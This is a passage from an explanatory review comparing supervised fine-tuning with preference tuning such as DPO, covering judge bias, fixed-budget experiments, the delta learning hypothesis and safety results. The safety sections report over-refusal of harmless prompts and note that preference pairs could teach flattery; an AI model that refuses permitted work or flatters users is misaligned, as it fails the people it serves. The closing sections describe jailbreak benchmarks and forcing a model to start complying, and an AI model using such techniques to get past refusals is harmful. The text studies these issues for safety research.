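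Judges are also noisy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated judgments at a setting that allows random variation and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in a win rate, but on a 100-question test they can still reverse a close ranking. On benchmarks where a judge scores each answer, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured noise of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median reported improvement was 0.28 points. The paper also found that AI judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and it attributed the noise to the scoring format, which is a reason to ask judges to compare two answers instead.

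The choice of judge also matters. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) consider AI judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But when judges marked answers as right or wrong, switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points.

### Why form is partly quality

Users often want the length and formatting that these corrections adjust for. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked a model at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Formatting can also make an answer more useful. Someone assembling a bookcase can follow a numbered list more easily than the same steps in a paragraph, so if preference tuning teaches a model to use a list there, it has improved the answer.

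Better answers are often longer because they contain more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, and no regression can separate the effects of quality and length in data like that. LMSYS makes the same point about its own adjustment, giving the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that adjustment made the rankings track ability better, as it should if style were only a bias. They recommend publishing both adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

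Formatting doesn't affect scores from programs that check code or a final number, so it doesn't explain the 6 to 7 points that DPO added to Olmo 3 Think's LiveCodeBench scores. In mathematics, a longer response can itself lead to a correct answer, which may be how DPO restored some of Olmo 3 Instruct's scores. These results are strong evidence that preference tuning can improve substance, but they don't show that a gain in chat scores reflects better substance, because the same tuning might improve a model's code and also make it pad its chat answers.

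Some votes for a fuller answer are mistakes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer but tended to be weaker on the qualities that matter for safety. Raw win rates are more trustworthy when the people judging can tell whether the extra material is correct.

### Checking a claimed gain

- Look for a comparison with the SFT checkpoint of the same model.
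- Find out who judged, and whether the same AI model also labelled the preference pairs. If it did, ask for a second judge from a different model family, or for people.
- Compare raw and length-controlled win rates for both checkpoints, along with their average answer lengths. Headings and bold text need a separate check.
- Read some of the prompts. AlpacaEval's are fairly simple instructions in English, and a gain on them may not carry over to long documents or specialist questions.
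- Work out the noise. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points even if the judge never changes its mind, and a second training run may differ by more.

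## Controlled experiments with equal data or equal budget

A team that can afford 10,000 more training examples can buy demonstrations, preference pairs or a mix of both. Raghavendra and colleagues compared different mixes in more than 1,000 training runs, which provide the most direct evidence on whether a preference stage is a better use of the money than more SFT. Other groups trained models on the same answers with the SFT loss and with DPO, then compared what the models learned.

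### Splitting a fixed number of examples

The runs covered four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following exact instructions and solving grade-school math problems. For each task separately, the team trained a base model with SFT and then DPO on a total of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of that total. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four smaller ones served as a check. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, while IFEval and GSM8K measured instruction following and math.

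With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, and the best mixtures usually contained more pairs than demonstrations. The pattern was similar when DPO was replaced with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a related method that can learn from single answers marked good or bad.

On three of the four tasks (all except exact instructions), 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. The smaller run used 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, and the larger one used 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The larger run had more of both, so its extra data apparently added almost nothing on these three tasks. On a narrow task like summarizing Reddit posts, a model may learn the format and style from a thousand or so demonstrations and gain little from more.

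The training method may have contributed to this. To save time, the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. A model trained this way might learn less from 15,000 demonstrations than one whose weights can all change.

In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. At least with DPO, a team has less reason to add a preference stage to improve math scores than to improve summaries.

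The team also never used the same prompt in both stages, because doing so had given worse results in early experiments. This somewhat supports the idea that the expert pairs in Qatar added little because they repeated questions from SFT.

### The cold start

Skipping SFT worked badly, a result Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. DPO alone brought little or no improvement on any task for the smaller base models. It eventually improved summaries and instruction following for the larger ones, but helped much less with math.

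They then fixed the total at 10,000 examples and used 10%, 1% or none of them for SFT. In mathematics, a small share of demonstrations made a large difference, and the team reports that using under 10% of the budget for SFT improved results by 15–20%. The improvement was more gradual for following exact instructions.

In one of their test problems, two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, together $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered "$200" without showing any work. After training on 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT, it began a numbered solution and then repeated the same meaningless line about total cost. After 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it got the right answer.

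The formula for the ideal tuned model predicts this kind of failure, because answers that are very rare before tuning stay rare after it. This base model often gave just a number or a phrase, and hardly ever a worked solution in the required format. Weakening the KL penalty helped slightly, as expected.

However, the math pairs may have exaggerated the contrast. Their answers came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. A Llama run with 10,000 examples and a 10% SFT share also trains on 1,000 demonstrations, so the pairs were close to on-policy for that run, but they were further from what the base model would write. The run with no SFT also depended, through these pairs, on demonstrations that its budget didn't count.

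### How prices move the best split

Counting examples ignores differences in price. If a demonstration costs more than a preference label, the same money buys fewer demonstrations, and the mixture looks better. Take the run with 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs. The table shows how many demonstrations a team could have bought with the same money:

| Price of a demonstration : price of a preference label | Demonstrations for the same money |
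|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 1,625 |
| 5 : 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 : 1 | 3,125 |
| 1 : 1 | 5,000 |
| 1 : 5 | 20,000 |

Raghavendra and colleagues replotted their Llama 3.1 8B results, for math and for following exact instructions, at five ratios of demonstration cost to preference-label cost. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a label, the mixture of the two has to beat SFT on only 1,625 demonstrations, but if it costs a fifth as much, the mixture has to beat SFT on 20,000. SFT alone was the better use of the budget only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a preference label.

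They estimate the real ratio at about 2 to 1 for synthetic data and between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 for human data, which favors preference pairs once a team has done some SFT. But a company with years of well-written support replies already has nearly free demonstrations and would still have to pay people to compare answers, so the bottom row of the table may be closest to its situation.

### The same answers under two objectives

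Comparisons at a fixed budget vary both the data and the objective. Researchers can isolate the effect of the objective by comparing DPO with continued SFT on the same chosen answers.

For example, Ettinger and colleagues' 7B development version of Olmo 3, described earlier, got worse after further SFT on a large Qwen model's answers. It improved when DPO was used instead, with the same answers paired with a small Qwen model's. The model had already trained on millions of demonstrations, so it may have had little left to learn from imitation.

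*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports the same comparison with answers that were no better than the model's own. The researchers took UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on what remained. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers itself and its 3-billion-parameter sibling wrote the rejected ones. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

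| Model and chosen answers | Before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO won all three comparisons, but mostly because SFT made the model worse. In the second row, DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT but only 0.6 points ahead of the original model. Continued SFT is therefore a weak baseline when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, since no sensible team would fine-tune on them. Studies should also report the model's scores before training.

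The small gains from DPO seem to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. When the researchers swapped the labels in the third experiment, so that the smaller model's answers counted as chosen, the average fell to 63.2.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The researchers explain this by arguing that the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", can teach a model something that neither answer could teach alone. They claim that for some preference pairs, imitating the chosen answer doesn't help because it is no better than the model's own work, but preference tuning on the pair still improves the model. Similarly, a good violinist might learn something about rhythm by comparing two bad performances, one with better rhythm than the other.

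A toy experiment measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
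| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model wrote 81 headings, turning nearly every word into one. The pairs show which direction is better but not where to stop. This is useful if the preferred responses are more correct. But if larger models also flatter users more than small ones do, training on pairs in which the larger model's response is preferred could also teach flattery.

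### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

The paper also proves a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a vector θ, and it puts a point *x* in class 1 if the dot product of θ and *x* is at least zero. A perfect vector θ\* defines the correct classes. If the points come from a standard normal distribution, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ\*. With α as the cosine of that angle,

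$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

Two teachers label each point, and training pushes the student toward the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. What remains, on average, is a push in the direction of the difference between the teachers, each scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

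θ<sub>c</sub> is the better teacher and θ<sub>r</sub> the worse one. Because the better teacher lies closer to θ\*, *v* always points partly toward θ\*, however bad both teachers are. Training helps the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_\perp, v_\perp\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here α<sub>0</sub>, α<sub>c</sub> and α<sub>r</sub> are the cosines for the student and the two teachers, *u* is the student's vector scaled to length one, and ⊥ marks the part of a vector at right angles to θ\*. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The other term measures how far the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's own.

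Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are then about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful signal is 0.28 × 0.35, about 0.10. In many dimensions, randomly chosen mistakes are nearly perpendicular, so the other term is usually close to zero. The researchers calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

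The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. If the three models' mistakes are exactly at right angles, a short calculation shows that stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. If training never stopped, the student would end up pointing along *v* and be right only about 57% of the time. The theorem shows that weak pairs can help, but it doesn't account for the size of the gains in language models. It is consistent with the heading experiment, where training also went far past the useful point.

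### A preference stage without a strong model

The researchers next tried the idea on a real pipeline, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT and keeping the prompts from its preference stage. The original recipe, like OLMo 2's, has GPT-4o score answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. The new recipe uses no judge and takes every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one. Generating the answers this way took about 6% of the original computation.

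The table gives scores after DPO. In brackets are the scores of the model that wrote the chosen answers.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 (45.8) | 79.8 (66.2) | 39.9 (41.6) | 15.8 (7.2) |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 (55.5) | 81.5 (75.7) | 40.9 (39.6) | 24.9 (18.7) |
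| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 (57.5) | 83.4 (77.7) | 42.6 (63.1) | 36.1 (17.8) |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original. It also raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data. The cheap dataset labels the larger model's answer in each pair as better. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it agreed 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels led to a slightly lower average.

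But a model that is weak on average can still be strong at particular skills. All three models that wrote the chosen answers beat the SFT checkpoint on MATH, one of them by 32 points, so learning from better answers could explain the gains there. GSM8K gives better evidence that a model can improve by training on a weaker model's answers. Qwen 1.5B scored nearly ten points below the checkpoint on it, yet training on pairs with Qwen's answers as the chosen ones still raised the checkpoint's score by 3.8 points. The recipe also avoids strong models only in the preference stage, since the SFT checkpoint had already been trained on data from people and from models such as GPT-4o.

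The researchers then made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The tuned model did better as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further gain. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both answers in such a pair were much better than the checkpoint's own, and DPO made both less likely. The researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid good behavior.

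Their comparison with better demonstrations matters most for the budget question. They ran SFT on answers from each Qwen model, up to the largest, and the checkpoint improved only when a stronger model had written the answers. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the checkpoint less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. If the answers are equally long, writing one with the 72B model takes about 16 times as much computation as writing a preference pair with the 3B and 1.5B models.

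The comparison favors DPO in two ways. First, for each writer, the researchers report the best DPO result among the available rejected answers. SFT doesn't use rejected answers, so its results involve no such selection. Second, the checkpoint had already been through a large SFT stage with strong data, which the researchers acknowledge may have reduced the benefit of more SFT. The result could differ for a model with weaker SFT training.

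### Experiments in which SFT wins or ties

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) describes over 300 experiments in which SFT often beats DPO. The researchers used two preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the newer BeaverTails, both with separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT or DPO for 700 steps of 16 examples each. Two of the models were base models and two had already been through instruction tuning. These are the AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 after LoRA training on BeaverTails' helpfulness data:

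| Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Vicuna (instruction-tuned LLaMA-1) | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 19.0% |

Across all settings, SFT won nine of twelve AlpacaEval comparisons on base models, with one practically tied. On instruction-tuned models, DPO won all twelve. SFT's wins are another case of the cold start, and the researchers recommend SFT followed by DPO. More SFT also lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's MMLU score from 53.5% to about 52%, while DPO left it between 52.9% and 53.5%.

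The same experiments show how much the data matters. In runs with a memory-saving form of LoRA, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 2.5% after SFT on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and 8.9% after DPO on the same data. With the BeaverTails data, it scored 8.1% after SFT and 15.3% after DPO. A team with poor data can therefore gain about as much by replacing the data as by changing the objective, and more by doing both. DPO also needed more computation than SFT on the same data, taking 60 to 90 minutes per run compared with 15 to 20.

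The results of Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, are harder to reconcile. They developed COALA, a cheaper method that leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on top of it, and used SFT and DPO as baselines. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores answers out of 10, SFT was ahead of or level with DPO in six of nine settings with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO won all nine, usually by a wide margin:

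| Model | Dataset | MT-Bench, SFT / DPO | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 3.6 / 1.9 | 6.2% / 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Tutoring dialogues | 8.1 / 6.1 | 6.8% / 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 5.0 / 3.9 | 7.4% / 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tutoring dialogues | 7.9 / 7.9 | 10.9% / 40.7% |

The AlpacaEval result deserves more weight than the MT-Bench scores because AlpacaEval has 805 questions, whereas Feng and Pilanci averaged the MT-Bench scores over only twenty. They also asked 107 people to choose among answers from four methods. On the tutoring data, people chose DPO's answer 28.8% of the time and SFT's 16.6%. On a film review task, they chose DPO's 24.8% of the time and SFT's 12.4%. Counting only the votes for DPO or SFT, DPO got 63% on the tutoring data and 67% on the film reviews, not far from InstructGPT's 73%.

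They add that DPO applied to a model without task-specific SFT often fails to surpass a large SFT model. This agrees with the cold-start experiments but provides little evidence about adding DPO after SFT.

### Using SFT for pairs that are too close

Pang and colleagues found a use for both objectives within the same dataset. They grouped UltraFeedback's pairs by whether the gap between the two answers' ratings was large, medium or small, then ran DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. Scores fell as the gaps shrank, which matches the experiments with Qwen models of different sizes. This affects much of the data, since about half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one point.

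Many teams discard preference pairs whose two answers are close in quality. Pang and colleagues instead ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then SFT on the chosen answers from the close ones. In their main experiment, those chosen answers came from 7,387 pairs with a score gap below half a point. The combination beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks scored by AI judges. Two nearly equal answers give DPO little contrast to learn from, but if both are good, either can still serve as a useful demonstration for SFT.

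However, their plain SFT model is not an equal-data baseline. Llama-3-8B scored 4.82 on MT-Bench after SFT and 5.94 after DPO, but the SFT model was trained on UltraChat, not on UltraFeedback, which was used for DPO. The 1.12-point gain therefore includes anything the model would have learned from UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts and chosen answers under any training objective. UltraFeedback's answers also come from a mixture of older models, so how much SFT could gain from them depends on how strong the starting model is.

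### What a fixed budget leaves out

All the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Raghavendra and colleagues chose that limit partly so that training would cost very little compared with annotation. With a much larger model, computation takes up more of the budget, and DPO needs more computation per example than SFT. But a larger base model may already produce more good answers for preference tuning to build on. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, DPO without SFT did improve style as the models grew.

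The experiments also used offline methods, mainly DPO. Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that online training could have raised the preference-tuned models' scores by several points, but a fixed-budget comparison would need to include its higher cost.

Bias from AI judges is less of a concern here than in most studies of preference tuning, because many of the scores come from benchmarks with known answers. In the fixed-budget study, though, GPT-4o wrote the math demonstrations, scored the math pairs, and judged the summaries and helpful answers. Its biases could explain some of the advantage of preference data on those summaries and answers, but hardly the results on following exact instructions, which a program scores.

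Raghavendra and colleagues also assume that suitable prompts already exist and that both stages need the same amount of engineers' time. The assumption about time is reasonable for a team building both stages from scratch, but less so for one that already has a working SFT pipeline. That team can add 10,000 demonstrations by rerunning the pipeline, but before it can benefit from 10,000 preference pairs, it has to set up DPO, choose β and a learning rate, and test several datasets.

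## Evidence on harmlessness

In the experiments so far, a better model was usually one that did more of what its users asked, but a safe model must decline some requests. SFT can teach this with example refusals, and preference tuning can teach it with pairs in which the safer answer is chosen. A team needs to know whether the pairs add anything once the model has learned from good refusals.

Researchers usually report the rate of harmful answers, or attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an answer a judge marks as unsafe. A model that refuses everything has a perfect rate of zero, so the rate means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, that the model declines. Robustness tests use adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a story, because a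 model that declines plain requests may still comply with disguised ones.

The measured rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the judge. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two safety classifiers to assess the same answers from the untuned Llama-3-8B. One classified 67.5% as unsafe and the other 24.7%. Some benchmarks count refusals instead of harm, so a model loses points for answering a dangerous question with safe, general advice.

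### The early RLHF projects

Anthropic described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply. Evasive replies do well on harmlessness but badly on helpfulness. Reward models trained on only one kind of judgment predicted the other poorly, and models pushed hard toward harmlessness became evasive. Larger models did better with a mixture of both. Because Anthropic didn't start from a model fine-tuned on written refusals, the study shows that preference data can teach harmlessness, but not that it teaches more than SFT does.

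OpenAI's InstructGPT data do include an SFT model. In one test, models continued snippets of web text and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score was 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 for SFT and 0.196 for InstructGPT, so SFT accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. Human raters found the SFT model's continuations the least toxic, though the team suspected that these were very short or degenerate. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one might expect from a model that follows instructions better. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data, so this is a weak test of what preference data about safety could do.

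Meta collected such data for Llama 2. It wrote a few thousand supervised safety demonstrations, then switched to RLHF, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score when a prompt was marked as risky or an answer scored as unsafe. In one experiment, Meta added safety data in steps while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. Safety scores rose, the worst answers mostly disappeared, and helpfulness scores held steady. Refusals of harmless prompts became more common, though they stayed rare outside a set of deliberately borderline prompts. Both the safety and helpfulness scores came from Meta's own reward models, a weakness shared by its charts of successive versions.

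Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made the trade-off explicit. They trained a reward model *R* on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model *C* on judgments of harm, then solved

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

In practice, the model maximizes *R* − λ*C*, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. A single reward model, by contrast, fixes the relative weight of the two goals before training begins.

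Three rounds of preference tuning cut the rate of harmful answers from about 53% to under 3% in a version of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. That is a large improvement, but the SFT model had hardly been taught to refuse, because its training data had little to do with safety.

### What a few hundred refusals achieve

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested plain SFT as an alternative by mixing between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations into 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. A few hundred demonstrations cut harmful answers sharply, with little effect on general ability. A fair baseline for Safe RLHF would therefore be Alpaca plus several hundred refusals, which one person could write in a week or two.

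As Bianchi and colleagues added more safety examples, their models began to over-refuse, declining harmless prompts that merely looked like dangerous ones. A plausible reason is that if nearly every SFT prompt that mentions killing is answered with a refusal, the model can fit the data by refusing whenever the word appears. A team can fix part of this within SFT by adding borderline prompts with real answers. It can also use preference pairs in which the needless refusal is the rejected answer, which penalizes the mistake directly.

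### The same safety pairs under SFT and DPO

Liu and colleagues trained four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people marked the safer of two answers. SFT trained the models to imitate the safer answer in each of about 27,000 pairs, while DPO used both answers. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over four other safety benchmarks and both classifiers. The last column shows results for their variant of DPO, which limits the influence of pairs that look mislabeled or have an unusually high loss.

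| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 52.3% | 52.7% | 41.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5% | 59.3% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3% | 64.0% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 62.4% | 14.4% | 0.6% |

DPO reduced harmful answers in every model, but SFT increased them substantially in three of the four, probably because the safer of two answers can still be harmful. On the dataset's test prompts, a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the untuned Qwen model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 69% of the time. Imitating these worse answers made Qwen less safe, and its win rate fell to 25%. The delta learning experiments showed the same effect on general ability.

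This is good evidence that contrasting answers can teach a model safety from bad examples. It is weak evidence against SFT on good ones, because PKU-SafeRLHF also labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and a team that wanted demonstrations would keep only the safe answers or write proper refusals. The experiment also started DPO from the base models, so it doesn't measure what DPO adds after SFT.

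Label quality also mattered. With the original labels, DPO reduced Pythia's rate of harmful answers on the dataset's test prompts from 73% to 57%, as measured by the stricter classifier. When Liu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, the rate fell only to 69%, a loss of about three quarters of the improvement.

The very low rates in the last column are less impressive than they look. All the aligned versions of Llama-3.2-3B tested had high over-refusal rates on a set of harmless prompts written to seem dangerous, and CompassDPO refused more of these prompts than ordinary DPO did. Some of CompassDPO's advantage therefore comes from refusing more often, so a team choosing between these methods should compare their over-refusal rates as well as their rates of harmful answers.

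A much smaller study did put DPO after SFT. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

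In the paper's results, harmlessness fell from 48% to 44% when DPO followed SFT, although the abstract claims that the combination beat the other models on all metrics. Pant used 50 prompts for each measure, so harmlessness fell by two answers and helpfulness rose by five. Each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so neither change is strong evidence of a real difference.

The scoring is also crude. One reward model rated every answer, and after inspecting samples by hand, Pant counted a score of at least −3 as harmless and a score above −2 as helpful. The reward model was trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a clumsy but innocent answer could count as harmful. The harmful prompts were those containing "kill", "murder" or "rape", and answers stopped after 50 tokens. A model this small often fails to write a sensible answer to any prompt, harmful or not,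 and the result is almost no evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### Safety at each stage of Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues tested all their Olmo 3 checkpoints for safety. The score, where higher is better, averages six benchmarks. Most of them are adversarial, and two of the six also penalize needless refusals.

| Model | SFT | DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (Olmo 3), 83.6 (Olmo 3.1) |
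| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO changed the average by between −3.2 and +1.9 points. The extra round of SFT that turned the Think SFT checkpoints into Instruct models raised it by 27 points at 32B and by 24 at 7B. That round covered about 2.2 million prompts, about 110,000 of them on safety. No preference stage in this family had nearly as large an effect, though removing the chain of thought may have contributed to the SFT gain.

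However, the averages hide a large change in the 32B Instruct model. One of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts and 250 harmless ones in the same style. The table shows the share of each kind that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 32B, SFT | 17.6% | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| Think 32B, DPO | 17.5% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
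| Think 32B, Olmo 3.1 | 71.7% | 7.7% | 2.0 |
| Instruct 32B, SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% | 2.1 |
| Instruct 32B, DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% | 2.7 |
| Instruct 7B, SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% | 2.1 |
| Instruct 7B, DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% | 2.4 |

The last column uses a standard calculation from signal detection theory to measure how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, separately from how readily it refuses. The calculation assumes that the model gives each prompt a score for how harmful it seems and refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of prompt, the two refusal rates determine how many standard deviations apart the average scores are. Raising the threshold would lower both refusal rates but leave this separation unchanged.

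By this measure, DPO didn't make the Instruct models worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and may have made them better. It also made them much less inclined to refuse. The apparent improvement at 32B is uncertain because a refusal rate of 0.4% is only one refusal in 250 prompts.

Whether a team should welcome the change depends on who uses the model. At the rates in the table, if 50 of 1,000 prompts like these were harmful, the 32B SFT model would refuse about 124 harmless prompts and fail to refuse 8 harmful ones. The DPO model would refuse about 4 harmless prompts and fail to refuse 24 harmful ones. The DPO model might therefore suit a writing assistant better, and the SFT model a service for teenagers.

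A model can fail to refuse a prompt and still give a harmless answer. The 32B Instruct model's scores fell on all three benchmarks that count refusals of adversarial prompts. On HarmBench, where a classifier judges whether the answer is unsafe, its score rose from 90.5 to 93.9, although HarmBench's prompts are also plainer than the adversarial ones. But its score fell from 95.5 to 89.3 on StrongReject, a test the team held out during development that grades how far an answer complies with a forbidden request, so at least some of the missing refusals did mean harmful answers.

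The preference pairs are a likely explanation. About a tenth of the Instruct models' DPO prompts concerned safety, but many of the chosen answers came from the large Qwen model, which refuses only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 0.7% of its harmless ones. After DPO, the 32B model's refusal rates were much closer to Qwen's. Teams building pairs for general ability should therefore check how the model that supplies the chosen answers responds to harmful prompts, or keep the safety pairs separate and label them for safety.

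The biggest rise after SFT, a 15-point gain over Olmo 3, came from the long reinforcement learning run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the gain, and the run's training data had no safety category. But some of the chat prompts came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, which includes safety prompts, so the AI judge may have rewarded some refusals. Refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts also rose, from 0.3% to 7.7%.

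Two held-out benchmarks measure something other than refusal. One consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, with wrong answers counted as safe. DPO lowered the safety score of all four models by 2 to 5 points, which mostly reflects a greater ability to answer questions. The other benchmark measures reliance on social stereotypes. After DPO, the models relied on stereotypes slightly more often when a question gave too little information to answer, and slightly less often when the text contained the answer.

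### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that." *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful prompts. The differences were concentrated in the first few tokens. When the researchers forced a base model to begin with a refusal phrase, it became nearly as safe as the aligned model. When they forced an aligned model to begin as if it were complying, it often gave the harmful answer.

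SFT on refusals produces this pattern because every example starts with the refusal, so the model is never trained on an answer that begins badly and then recovers. In theory, preference tuning affects more than the start of an answer because it scores whole answers. The ideal tuned model from the RLHF formula gives extra probability to any answer with a high reward, including one that starts to comply and then stops.

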